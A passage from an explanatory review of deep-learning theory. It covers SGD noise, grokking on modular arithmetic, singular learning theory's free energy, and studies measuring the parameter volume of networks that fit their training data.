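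Blanc and colleagues suggest that something like the label-noise effect may nonetheless occur in ordinary SGD on hard-to-fit data. Training with fresh label errors of ±δ is equivalent to training on two copies of each example with conflicting labels, which no network can fit exactly. Batches drawn from a large, difficult data set might keep the steps large for long enough to have a similar effect. Blanc and colleagues propose this as a direction for research but do not prove it.

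The estimates make a large noise-driven drift unlikely in the 64-epoch experiments but can't exclude it. Those runs used adaptive optimisers, and Li and colleagues leave the extension to Adam for future work. The theory also deals with vanishingly small learning rates, so the step counts at 0.01 are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

### Slow diffusion

Noise also affects how far a network travels before it fits the data. In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) concluded that networks trained with large batches usually generalise worse because they have taken too few steps, and that a suitable training schedule could remove the difference entirely. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), they lengthened training in proportion to the batch size, so a batch 16 times as large gets 16 times as many epochs.

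One explanation is a slow form of diffusion, in which the distance between the weights and their starting point grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, t. If the distance is proportional to ln t, a network that has taken 1,000 steps must reach a million in total to double its distance. An ordinary random walk, whose distance grows like √t, would need only 4,000. The survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) stresses the early phase with a high learning rate, where longer training lets the network reach more distant and perhaps flatter minima.

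This is evidence that training length changes where a network ends up, but it mostly concerns the phase before the learning rate falls. The logarithmic growth in distance is also ambiguous, because margin growth in a linear classifier lengthens the weight vector like ln t without any noise. A plot of distance against time therefore cannot on its own distinguish diffusion from margin growth, and identifying the cause would not show how many test labels have changed.

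The number of steps does not fully explain the effect of batch size. Smith and Le trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 images of digits, using a constant learning rate. They compared batches of 1 to 1,000 images after the same 10,000 steps, and test accuracy still peaked at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size was proportional to the learning rate and, for large enough training sets, to the number of training examples, as the noise-scale formula predicts. Hoffer and colleagues themselves present a normalisation method that narrows the gap in test accuracy between small and large batches without extra steps.

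In Smith and Le's experiments, the advantage of small batches shrank considerably when they penalised large weights. With this penalty, full-batch training, which has no batch noise, took longer to converge but reached a similar accuracy. In that small network, at least, longer training and a weight penalty could replace most of the benefit of the noise. They did not measure the distribution over functions, which could differ even when accuracy is similar.

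### The long-run distribution of SGD

If training continued indefinitely with noise that never faded, SGD could reach a steady state of its own. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, worked out its general form for small learning rates. In the long run, SGD spends almost all its time near critical points, where the average gradient is zero. It visits each connected group of critical points with a frequency roughly proportional to

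e^(−E/η)

This resembles the Langevin density, with the learning rate as the temperature. But the energy E depends on both the noise and the loss, so the most visited region need not be the one with the lowest loss.

Small differences in energy greatly change how often training visits a region. At a learning rate of 0.01, a region whose energy is 0.1 above the minimum is visited about 1/22,000 as often as the lowest region. At 0.02, the ratio is about 1/150. P_B does not depend on the learning rate or the noise, so this distribution would match P_B only if both were specially chosen. Taken at face value, the result means that unlimited training generally leads away from exact Bayesian sampling.

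Azizian and colleagues' result does not apply directly to the networks in question. They assume noise in every direction at every point, which batch noise cannot satisfy when there are more weights than examples. They also assume that the loss grows without limit as the weights grow, which fails for cross-entropy on perfectly classified data unless there is a weight penalty. Finally, they treat each group of critical points as a unit, so the frequencies don't determine how a run divides its time within one connected set of perfect fits, and that division determines the probabilities of different functions. Researchers are still studying how SGD relates to Bayesian sampling, for example in *Almost Bayesian* (2025) by Hennick and De Baerdemacker, which concerns the fractal dynamics of SGD.

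Training may also be far too short to reach the steady state. Equations that approximate SGD by continuous random motion become accurate over any fixed time as the learning rate falls, but they take exponentially longer to converge to a long-run distribution. Li and colleagues similarly estimate that jumps between separate basins should take at least on the order of e^(1/η) steps, where η is the learning rate. Ignoring constants, that is about 10^43 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, compared with 10,000 for drift within a basin.

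## When the learned function changes long after the data are fitted

Some networks change the function they compute long after they have fitted the training data, but within a number of steps that researchers can run. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on arithmetic tables and found that test accuracy could take about a thousand times as many steps as training accuracy to get close to 100%. They called this delayed generalisation grokking. In such cases, stopping at the first fit gives a different function from training for much longer, which raises the question of which function has the higher posterior probability.

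### Grokking in modular arithmetic

Arithmetic modulo 97 wraps round like the hours on a clock, so 96 + 2 = 1. In their main experiment, Power and colleagues trained a small transformer, the architecture behind current language models, on division modulo 97. The network had about 400,000 weights. They presented each number as a separate symbol, which gave the network no information about order or size. They trained it on a random half of the 9,312 equations in the full table and tested it on the other half.

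Training accuracy became nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and approached perfection only near step 1,000,000. Test loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, then fell.

A guess is right once in 97 attempts, so a network at chance level gets about 48 of the 4,656 test equations right. A million steps later it gets nearly all of them right. The functions it computes at these two points disagree on about 99% of the test inputs, so any 100 test inputs would reveal the difference.

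The overtraining runs of Mingard and colleagues would have been far too short to show such a late change. An epoch on the division task takes about nine steps at the usual batch size of 512 in these experiments, so 64 further epochs would add fewer than 600 steps. Test accuracy began to rise only after about 11,000 epochs.

The delay also depends on how much data the network has. Power and colleagues measured this on a second task, combining permutations of five objects. When the training set held between 25% and 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the table lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% multiplies the time by between five and eight. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall as the set shrank. With plentiful data, training and test accuracy rose almost together. The handwritten-digit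 experiments resemble this case, since those networks already classified about 98% of test images correctly when they first fitted the training set.

### Cheaper circuits under weight decay

Weight decay penalises large weights by shrinking every weight slightly at each training step. It helped more than any other change to training that Power and colleagues tried, and required less than half as much data as most of the others.

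*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes grokking to competition between two kinds of circuit, meaning internal mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs. One memorises the training examples and the other computes the general rule. Once both give correct training labels, larger outputs still lower the cross-entropy loss, but they require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. The total loss is therefore lowest when the network relies on the circuit that produces the largest outputs for a given weight norm, which the paper calls the more efficient circuit. Grokking occurs if the general circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn. The network memorises first, then gradually shifts weight norm from the memorising circuit to the general one.

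They expect the general circuit to be more efficient on a large enough training set because a memorising circuit needs larger weights to store each new example. A circuit that computes the rule already gives the right answer for new examples and needs no change. At some critical training-set size, the two circuits are equally efficient.

Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, so that those networks could only memorise. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm to reach the same output strength, while networks that had learned the rule needed about the same norm for every training set size.

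They also reversed grokking, an effect they call ungrokking. They trained networks on the whole table until the networks generalised perfectly, then continued training on only part of it. When that part was below a threshold size, test accuracy fell to almost zero. The final accuracy was practically the same for every strength of weight decay they tried. The networks moved away from the correct function even though it fitted every remaining example, which suggests that the end point depends more on the data and the penalty than on where the run began.

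Training can take a very long time to reach its end point. In 200 runs with training sets slightly above the estimated critical size, at least six networks clearly ended with intermediate test accuracy. Many others stayed at an intermediate level for millions of epochs before generalising fully. Varma and colleagues guess that longer training would also have brought many of the runs that ended at intermediate accuracy to full accuracy.

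This explanation applies to a penalised loss, and adding a penalty differs from training for longer. Weight decay acts as a Gaussian prior under Langevin dynamics, so stronger decay means a narrower prior. In a homogeneous network, this leaves P_B unchanged because P_B depends only on the direction of the weights. But it changes a posterior that uses the loss as its likelihood. Under a narrow prior, only functions that produce large outputs from small weights can have a low loss, so this posterior shifts towards efficient circuits. A network that groks under weight decay may therefore be approaching a posterior that differs from P_B.

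A prior in favour of small weights may explain only part of the benefit of weight decay. Power and colleagues reached this conclusion after finding that pulling the weights towards their random starting values instead of towards zero also helped, though less.

### A switch from an early bias to a late one

For one class of networks, a theorem gives the time of the switch. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, studied smooth homogeneous networks with large starting weights and weak weight decay. The starting weights are αθ₀, where α is a large number and θ₀ is a fixed vector for which the network's output is zero. During the first phase of gradient flow,

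θ(t) ≈ α e^(−λt) θ₀

where λ is the strength of the weight decay. The weights shrink but hardly change direction. In a homogeneous network of degree L, the effect of a small change in direction on the output is multiplied by (α e^(−λt))^L. While this factor is large, a tiny turn is enough to fit the training data. The network is then almost linear in its weights, and it behaves like the largest-margin classifier for its initial NTK.

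The factor falls to 1 at time

t = (ln α)/λ

From this time on, the network can fit the data only by substantially changing the direction of its weights. It leaves the kernel solution and approaches a stationary point of its own margin problem. The switch is abrupt for large enough α. For such α, the network still has the kernel's classifier at 99% of this time, and its weights come close to a stationary point before 101% of it.

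Lyu and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a two-layer ReLU network on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, using full-batch gradient descent. The network fitted its training data within a million steps, but test accuracy stayed near chance until it jumped to 100% at around ten million steps. At their learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay of 0.0001, decay alone takes five million steps to shrink the weights by a factor of e, so the timing has the order of magnitude that the theory predicts. Larger starting weights or weaker decay delayed the jump.

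Lyu and colleagues trained a linear classifier built from squared weights, similar to the two-weight model used to illustrate label noise. Early in training, the classifier is biased towards spreading importance over all the inputs, and later towards concentrating it on a few. In one task, only three of 100,000 inputs mattered. Ignoring constants, learning this rule takes about 3 × 100,000 examples under the early bias and about 9 ln(100,000), or 104, under the late bias. With 256 examples, the classifier generalised poorly at first and later reached 100% test accuracy, though the late function is not always the better one.

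They then chose a task that suited the early bias, in which a rule using many inputs separated the two classes by a wide margin. Trained on 32 examples, the classifier at first reached 100% test accuracy, but after much longer training its accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which is chance. They call this misgrokking. Long training had the same bias in both tasks, and the only difference was how well that bias suited the data.

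*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes a related explanation that does not need weight decay, in which grokking results from feature learning that starts late. The network first fits the data with its initial features, as the infinite-width theory describes. This is called lazy training. The features change only later, when the network moves into rich training.

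Their main example is a two-layer network learning a target that depends on the square of one hidden combination of D inputs. The initial kernel gives most of its weight to linear functions, so it needs on the order of D² examples to learn this target, while a network that learns features needs on the order of D. With 100 inputs, and ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples compared with 100. When the training set is between those sizes, the network can first reduce its training loss with a kernel solution that generalises badly, then improve as its hidden units align with the hidden combination.

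Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. When the output is multiplied by 100, the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far to fit the data, so the network's features change less. Larger constants lengthened the delay and small ones removed it. Changing the constant also removed the delay in a one-layer transformer from earlier grokking research.

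In a classification task, multiplying every output by the same positive constant changes no predicted label, so the prior P(f) and the posterior P_B(f|S) stay the same. In this experiment, however, the constant determined whether a network generalised early or late. Two networks with the same P_B can therefore have very different optimiser distributions at a given step, so P_B alone cannot determine P_t at a fixed t.

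*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formalises the two phases as fast convergence to the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift to the rich one along the set of weights that fit the data. But late feature learning cannot explain every case. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in Gaussian processes, Bayesian neural networks and linear regression, the last of which has no features to learn. They also induced it on arithmetic data by adding inputs that carried only spurious information.

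### Late change without weight decay

Isolating the effect of training time requires runs without weight decay. Power and colleagues switched weight decay off in their main illustration, a run on division, to show how late generalisation can begin. Kumar and colleagues give another example, a two-layer network that groks on modular arithmetic while its weight vector grows longer. This contradicts any explanation that requires the weights to shrink. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), researchers often observe a correlation between weight length and grokking, but the causal relationship remains unclear.

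Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest that some other effect of gradient descent, possibly the growth of the margin, favours the general circuit in the same way as weight decay. If so, removing weight decay would slow the transition but not prevent it.

Lyu and colleagues tested margin growth in isolation. They trained the modular-addition network without weight decay, using the full training set for each update and keeping the updates small enough to stay close to gradient flow. The network eventually generalised, but extremely slowly, as the last row shows.

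| Task and method | Weight decay | Time to fit training data | Time to generalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division, transformer, Adam | None | Under 10^3 steps | About 10^6 steps |
| Addition, two-layer network, gradient descent | 0.0001 | Within 10^6 steps | About 10^7 steps |
| Multiplication table with 5% of entries known, gradient descent | 0.0001 | About 10 steps | About 10^6 steps |
| Addition, two-layer network, near gradient flow | None | Early | Between times 10^(10^2) and 10^(10^4) |

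The last row gives the sum of the learning rates over all steps, not the number of steps. Lyu and colleagues reached such large values by raising the learning rate in inverse proportion to the loss, since the experiment would be infeasible at a constant rate.

Computer arithmetic would also prevent such a late change. The loss falls roughly as one over the training time, so at time 10^(10^4) it would be about 10^(−10,000). Double precision cannot represent positive numbers below about 5 × 10^(−324). In single precision the problem can arise much earlier. If a program computes the loss as ln(1 + e^(−z)), the sum rounds to 1 once the output z exceeds about 17. The computed loss and its gradient are then zero, although in exact arithmetic the weights would keep moving. A network that has stopped changing may therefore have reached a numerical limit rather than a stable function.

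The transformer took only a million steps without weight decay, so margin growth under gradient flow is unlikely to have driven the change in its function. Training used noisy batches and Adam, which divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, so the steps do not shrink in line with the loss. The experiment shows that further training alone can replace nearly the whole function, but it does not separate the contributions of the optimiser, the noise and the growing margin.

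### Towards the posterior or away from it

A rough calculation gives the conditions under which P_B favours the correct table. Suppose that the correct division table has prior probability e^(−K), and that all other functions label each equation as if by guessing. Each new training example then removes 96/97 of the remaining prior probability of the others, and removes nothing from the correct table. After m examples, the correct table is more probable than all the others together if

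m > K / ln 97

With the 4,656 examples of the division run, this holds if the prior probability of the correct table exceeds 97^(−4,656). A flat prior would fall short, because it would give every table a probability of only 97^(−9,312), but the threshold is so low that a moderate bias towards simple functions would be enough.

The outputs of real memorising functions are not independent across inputs, and K is unknown, so the calculation shows only what is plausible. It gives the same pattern that Varma and colleagues found, a critical amount of data beyond which the general rule is favoured, but it uses prior probability where they used weight length. If the training set is above that threshold, a network at first fit expresses a function that is very improbable under P_B, and the late change moves it towards the posterior. The forum hypothesis predicts the opposite. The Bayesian account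 would also fail seriously at the first fit, because almost every run would then express the wrong kind of function.

A study by Zhang and co-workers (not the group that trained networks on random labels) supports this reading. According to *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), the study treats the training loss as an energy and uses entropy to measure how much of weight space corresponds to a given state. States that generalise had higher entropy and were accessible, but networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, stayed in low-entropy states for a long time. Zhang and co-workers compare this to glass, which relaxes towards equilibrium extremely slowly. An earlier study, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), likewise found that networks trained with Adam had much lower test accuracy than the equilibrium average at the same training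 loss.

Entropy shows which states have the most volume, but not how or when a training run reaches them. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* raises this objection, noting that the entropy analysis simply attributes the delay to weak gradients after the loss has fallen.

*How to explain grokking* (2024) proposes that the parameters take a random walk through the zero-loss region and end in a wide valley because wide valleys have more volume. A random walk needs about k² steps to cover a distance that directed motion covers in k. If the paths to fitting the data and to reaching the valley are similar in length, the time to generalise should be the square of the time to fit. This matches the division run, which took 10^3 steps to fit the data and 10^6 to generalise.

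The square law matches few other results. In the multiplication-table experiment, the square of the fitting time would be about 100 steps, but generalisation took about a million. Those runs used full-batch gradient descent, which has no random noise, so grokking does not require a random walk. In the permutation experiments, a smaller training set greatly increased the time to generalise but not the time to fit. The square law cannot explain this unless the paths also change length. Noise may still help, since Power and colleagues found that adding noise improved generalisation.

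Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, approach the question from the other end and calculate how the posterior itself changes. They analyse networks that Langevin dynamics has brought to equilibrium, so their distribution is a Bayesian posterior and training time does not enter. One of their networks learns from a teacher whose output depends on a single direction in the input space. For each hidden unit, they track how far its weights point in that direction. The result depends on

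u = n² σ_a² / (σ⁴ d N)

where n is the number of examples, σ² the noise variance, d the number of inputs, N the number of hidden units and σ_a² the scale of the output weights. For one choice of teacher, every hidden unit ignores the teacher's direction while u is below about 30.2. At that value a second kind of hidden unit appears, which is aligned with the teacher, and the two kinds coexist like droplets in vapour. With still more data, all the units align. Since u grows with n², moving from u = 10 to the threshold takes about 74% more examples.

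If a run reaches equilibrium, its length matters less than whether u is above the threshold. No amount of training produces lasting aligned units unless u is above it. When it is, a slow run may produce them long after fitting the data, which an observer would see as grokking in time.

As Rubin and colleagues acknowledge, the calculation removes the gap between training and test performance that defines grokking, because it replaces sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs. They checked separately that the feature learning also occurs with finite training sets, where the gap can appear. A plot of test accuracy against time cannot confirm that a network has gone through such a transition either. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) points out that late generalisation, sudden reorganisation and slow dynamics do not by themselves imply one particular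 kind of phase transition, and proposes testing how the change depends on the size of the system.

The formula can also be used to choose which version of the posterior to use. With everything else fixed, u falls as the number of hidden units rises, so a wide enough network stays in the phase that connects smoothly to a Gaussian process. For a narrower network trained on the same data, u can be above the threshold. When that network groks, it may move away from the NNGP while approaching the posterior for its own width. On a task like this, estimating P_B with an NNGP, as Mingard and colleagues did for digits, could give the wrong direction of movement.

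### Free energy and the learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a more general account of when a posterior changes its preferred solution. It concerns models in which many weight settings give the same function. For a region of weight space around one solution, the free energy is minus the logarithm of the region's total posterior weight, before normalisation. For large n it is approximately

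F ≈ nL + c ln n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's loss per example and c is its learning coefficient. A lower free energy means a higher posterior probability.

The learning coefficient c describes how quickly the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks as ε decreases. This volume is roughly proportional to ε^c. A posterior based on n examples allows an excess loss of about 1/n, so the available volume is proportional to n^(−c). The negative logarithm of that volume gives the term c ln n.

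For a single weight w whose excess loss is w², the values within the tolerance form an interval of width proportional to √ε, so c is 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, the interval is wider, with width proportional to ε^(1/4), so c is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to c. The learning coefficient is therefore roughly half the effective number of weights, where a weight that the data constrain only loosely counts as less than one.

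Suppose that a simple solution has a loss 0.001 higher than a complex one, and that its learning coefficient is lower by 5. The posterior prefers the simple solution as long as

0.001 n < 5 ln n

which holds up to about n = 54,500. At 10,000 examples, the simple solution is favoured by a factor of about 5 × 10^15. At 100,000, the complex one is favoured by nearly 3 × 10^18. Close to the switching point, about 2,500 examples are enough to change the odds by a factor of ten. A gradual increase in data therefore produces a sudden change in the preferred solution.

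P_B does not contain this trade-off, because two functions that fit the training set have the same loss term however large n is. The volumes of their cells in the zero-error region do not change with n, so the learning coefficient is zero for both. The functions differ only in the logarithm of these volumes, a constant that the free-energy formula leaves out. The formula applies to posteriors in which a solution's weight varies with its loss.

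The omitted constant can matter even there. In the example, the simple solution's advantage peaks at 5,000 examples, where the exponent is about 38. If the complex region were larger in volume by a further factor of more than e^38 (about 3 × 10^16), it would have the higher posterior probability at every n, and there would be no switch. P_B varies by hundreds of orders of magnitude between functions, so a factor of this size is quite possible. Critics of the theory suspect that such constants often outweigh the main terms when weights greatly outnumber examples. Its defenders reply that similar approximations work well at finite n in many fields, and that experiments should settle whether they work for a given network.

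A low learning coefficient also need not mean a simple function. Let s(x) be a simple function and h(x) an intricate one, and consider a model with one weight v:

f(x) = s(x) + (1 − v²)(h(x) − s(x))

At v = 0 the model expresses h, and a small error in v changes the output in proportion to v². The excess loss is proportional to v⁴, so h has a learning coefficient of 1/4. At v = 1 the model expresses s, and a small error changes the output in direct proportion, so s has a coefficient of 1/2. The intricate function, h, has the lower coefficient only because of how the model maps weights to functions. To explain why neural networks generalise, the theory therefore needs the same extra assumption as the Bayesian account, that their parameter-function map favours simple functions.

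Both critics and leading supporters of the theory warn against reading it as a result about SGD, since its theorems concern Bayesian learning. Some supporters expect the posterior probabilities of different regions to govern the course of SGD to a significant degree, but they say this remains to be shown. Even for a Bayesian learner, they add, the theory shows only that a very large model need not generalise poorly, and does not yet explain why a particular network generalises well. Some critics think the gap between SGD and Bayesian sampling matters less, because the two agree fairly well in experiments. In grokking, that agreement is in doubt at the point when the network first fits the training data.

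### Training time and the amount of data

The n in the free-energy formula is the number of training examples. A network that trains for a million epochs on 10,000 images still has n = 10,000, so its posterior never changes, and the formula gives no reason to expect a switch during the run. If the function changes late, the change is dynamical, meaning that it comes from the optimiser's path through weight space. In a Bayesian transition, by contrast, the posterior concentrates on a different solution as data are added.

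All the grokking runs on arithmetic tables used a fixed training set, so the change in the learned function came from the training dynamics. The posterior may still have determined which function the runs ended with, as in the comparison with glass, but it cannot have determined when they reached it.

The distinction is less clear when a network sees each example only once. After t steps with batches of B examples, such a network has seen n = Bt examples. With batches of 128, it would pass the switching point of 54,500 examples after 426 steps. A change in the learned function at that step could be a Bayesian transition or a dynamical one that happened to occur then. Rubin and colleagues remark that networks often change in similar ways with training time and with data set size, which makes the two hard to tell apart. One could separate them by training only on the examples already seen,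 starting just before the change. If the function still changes, new data were not necessary.

Noise complicates this test. In a posterior at temperature T, the loss term is nL/T, and n enters the free energy only through the ratio n/T. Lowering the temperature therefore has the same effect as adding data. With n = 10,000, the switch in the example would occur at a temperature of about 0.18. Similarly, the formula for u depends on n and the noise variance σ² only through n/σ². A run on a fixed training set could in principle cross a threshold because its noise decreases, for instance when the researcher lowers the learning rate. This argument holds for Langevin dynamics, but SGD's noise is too uneven for its learning rate to act as a true temperature.

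A general solution can also be temporary when the amount of data increases. The simple solution in the free-energy example works reasonably well everywhere, and the posterior gives it more weight until there are enough examples for its slightly higher loss to outweigh its simplicity. The posterior then gives more weight to a more specialised solution.

Transformers sometimes show this sequence. Varma and colleagues discuss work by Singh and co-workers on networks that can answer a question either by learning from examples in the input (in-context learning) or by recalling an answer stored in their weights. Without weight decay, the networks first learned from context and later switched to recall, but with weight decay, in-context learning remained strong. Varma and colleagues suggest that the in-context circuit is more general and more efficient, so weight decay protects it.

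The free-energy formula could describe the same switch if recall has the lower loss and the higher learning coefficient. The effect of weight decay does not favour either explanation, because a penalty on weight length also changes the posterior. Misgrokking shows that a good general solution can disappear without new data, since the classifier in that experiment had the same 32 examples throughout.

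More data can favour either a general solution or a specialised one. In modular addition, the general rule fits every new example perfectly, while memorising more examples requires a more complex solution, so more data favours the general rule. Theensuing preference is reversed in the free-energy example because the general solution makes a small error on each example, and its total error grows with the data.

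## Measuring how much parameter volume trained networks occupy

The only unknown in the calculation for the division table was the share of weight space that expresses the correct table. Mingard and colleagues estimated most such shares with an infinitely wide network, whose posterior can differ from that of a finite one. Other researchers have measured volumes in finite networks.

Most of these studies tested the volume hypothesis, which Chiang and co-workers proposed in 2022. It holds that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy a much larger volume than those that generalise badly. This claim is weaker than the Bayesian account because it concerns only the total volume at each level of test accuracy, not the probability of any single function.

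If SGD sampled fits in proportion to their volume, trained networks and random fits would have the same average accuracy. A difference in average accuracy therefore counts against P_t(f|S) ≈ P_B(f|S). This difference may already exist when the network first fits the data, so it does not by itself show an effect of training time. Isolating that effect requires comparing the same networks at two or more stopping times, which few of these studies did.

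### Guess and Check on small training sets

Guess and Check samples P_B exactly, but the number of random networks it must draw grows exponentially with the size of the training set. If random networks labelled images by coin flips, only about one in four billion would fit 32 examples. Researchers have therefore used it on two-class tasks with at most a few dozen images.

On small tasks of this kind, Chiang and co-workers found that randomly drawn networks that fit the training data generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. They concluded that any bias of SGD is a secondary effect. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the similarity to the starting weights. Chiang and co-workers had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. Large weights produce large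 outputs, so the loss and its gradient become tiny as soon as the network fits its data, and SGD practically stops while the margin is still small.

Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. SGD reached a mean test accuracy of 83.6% with large starting weights, close to the 82.8% of Guess and Check, and 96.3% with standard starting weights. The scale of the weights made no difference to Guess and Check, because multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by a positive constant leaves every predicted label the same.

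The original agreement was therefore between random fits and networks that had in effect stopped training early. This resembles first-fit stopping, where Mingard and colleagues also found agreement, but the scale of the starting weights can affect more than the effective length of training. In Kumar and colleagues' grokking experiments, a similar change of scale determined when a network learned features.

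Peleg and Hein also objected to how Chiang and co-workers compared networks of different widths. Losses are comparable only after dividing out the scale of the weights. Chiang and co-workers did this by dividing the output by the product of the weight matrices' norms, which works within one architecture but distorts comparisons between widths. Peleg and Hein divided instead by the steepest slope of the output with respect to the input, measured over the training and test images, which roughly turns the output into a distance from the decision boundary. Among random fits with similar normalised losses, wider networks looked better under Chiang and co-workers' method and worse under Peleg and Hein's.

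Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on plain test accuracy, which needs no normalisation. Widening the network improved SGD's accuracy but had little effect on that of Guess and Check. It also left P(S), the probability that a random network fits the training data, almost unchanged. Adding layers lowered both P(S) and Guess and Check's accuracy, while SGD's accuracy stayed level or fell. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least for training sets this small.

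Peleg and Hein trained networks with SGD for 60 epochs in batches of two images, or 480 steps for 16 images, without stopping when a network first fit the training data. They also looked at shorter runs. After one epoch, the SGD networks had normalised losses similar to those of random fits but higher test accuracy, both on average and among networks with similar normalised losses. Some of SGD's advantage therefore appeared before any long training.

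### Continuing from a random fit

In one experiment, Peleg and Hein isolated the effect of overtraining. They took 500 networks that Guess and Check had found, all of which classified the 16 training images correctly, and trained them further with SGD. Mean test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%. Most of the networks improved, and they ended with much the same accuracies and normalised losses as networks trained from ordinary random weights.

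These networks started as exact draws from P_B, so the optimiser distribution initially equalled the posterior, and any later change was a departure from it. On the 2,008 test images, the average number of mistakes fell from about 351 to 100, so at least 250 predictions per network must have changed on average. SGD therefore does not preserve the posterior in this setting, even when it starts there.

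The forum hypothesis predicts specifically that overtraining favours functions with a low P_B. Peleg and Hein conclude that the networks that generalise well occupy only a small part of the zero-error region. This does not show that each of their functions has a low P_B, because a group of functions can have a small total volume while each member has a fairly large volume for a single function. There are about 10^230 times as many ways to make 351 mistakes on 2,008 images as to make 100, so the functions with 351 mistakes could together hold nearly all the volume even if each were far less probable than a function with 100.

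The majority vote that Bernstein and colleagues described would produce this pattern. Each random fit makes its own mistakes, but the list of majority labels is more accurate and can also be the most probable single list. Deciding between the two readings would require measuring the probabilities of individual functions, which requires far fewer than 2,008 test images.

The size of the training set also matters. Sixteen images leave a broad posterior, so overtraining can lead to many different functions. In Mingard and colleagues' main experiment, 10,000 images had already concentrated the posterior on a few tens of functions.

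### Theorems for wide and deep products

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that random sampling can fail completely where gradient descent succeeds. They studied matrix factorisation, in which the model is a product of d weight matrices:

W = W_d W_(d−1) … W_1

The theory also allows an activation function between the factors. The target is a low-rank matrix, meaning that a few row and column patterns generate all its entries. The training data are linear measurements of the target, and the generalisation loss is the error in all the directions that the measurements leave undetermined. In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices, 15 measurements left ten directions undetermined.

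The first theorem covers linear and tanh activations, among others. As the width k of the factors grows, fitting the measurements stops making good generalisation more likely, so Guess and Check generalises no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. For Gaussian weights, the difference the training data makes to the probability of a low generalisation loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

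This is because, under the prior, the entries of a very wide random product behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so knowing 15 combinations of them gives no information about the ten combinations independent of those 15. In Gaussian process terms, the training and test outputs have zero covariance, so conditioning on one has no effect on the other.

Gradient descent can do better because it doesn't have to draw from this prior. Alexander and colleagues cite an earlier theorem for two-layer linear factorisations, which guarantees a low generalisation loss after on the order of 1/η steps, up to logarithmic factors, where η is the learning rate. The guarantee applies at one stopping time and requires starting weights whose variance shrinks as fast as k^(−13.5), whereas the theorem about random draws keeps the variance fixed. The two results therefore cover procedures with different starting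 distributions, and comparing them doesn't show the effect of longer training.

Depth has the opposite effect. For a linear factorisation of depth d and a target of rank one, with the product rescaled to unit size, the probability that a random fit generalises badly falls at least as fast as 1/d. Multiplying many random matrices makes some directions dominate. If every factor stretched one direction 1.5 times as much as another, ten factors would stretch it about 58 times as much. A deep random product is therefore close to rank one before it is fitted to any data. This helps only because the target also has rank one.

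In experiments with linear, tanh and Leaky ReLU activations, Guess and Check generalised worse as width increased and better as depth increased. Gradient descent generalised well throughout, though less well with Leaky ReLU. Peleg and Hein had found that randomly sampled networks that fit the training data generalised worse with depth, but *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* reports that depth helped in a small network that separated points on a spiral. The effect of depth on parameter volume seems to depend on the task and on how researchers scale the random weights.

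Alexander and colleagues note that their bounds contain unspecified constants, so the bounds are informative only for sufficiently wide or deep products. The width theorem also keeps the permitted training loss fixed as the width grows, so a stricter limit on the loss might still let random fits generalise.

### Wang–Landau sampling

Guess and Check is hopeless for a training set of several hundred images. Wang–Landau sampling, a method from statistical physics, estimates the volumes with a random walk that seeks out rare weight settings. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, applied it to networks whose weights are all either +1 or −1, so that volume becomes a matter of counting. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, and let G(A, Q) be the current estimate of it. The method works as follows:

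1. Set G to 1 for every pair of accuracies, and choose an update factor f, usually e ≈ 2.72.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and calculate the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the flip with probability min(1, G(A, Q)/G(A′, Q′)), and otherwise restore the old weights.
4. Multiply G by f at the current pair of accuracies, and record a visit there.
5. Once the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, clear the record of visits, replace f with √f and continue from step 2.

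If G stayed fixed, the walk would visit each pair in proportion to g/G, so equal visits mean that G has become proportional to g. If one pair contains a million times as many weight settings as another, ordinary random sampling would visit the rarer pair once for every million visits to the other. The weighted walk visits both equally often, and the ratio of a million appears in G. Each visit changes G by a factor of f, so smaller values of f refine the estimate. Pakman and colleagues stopped when ln f had fallen from 1 to 2^(−17), which requires taking the square root of f 17 times.

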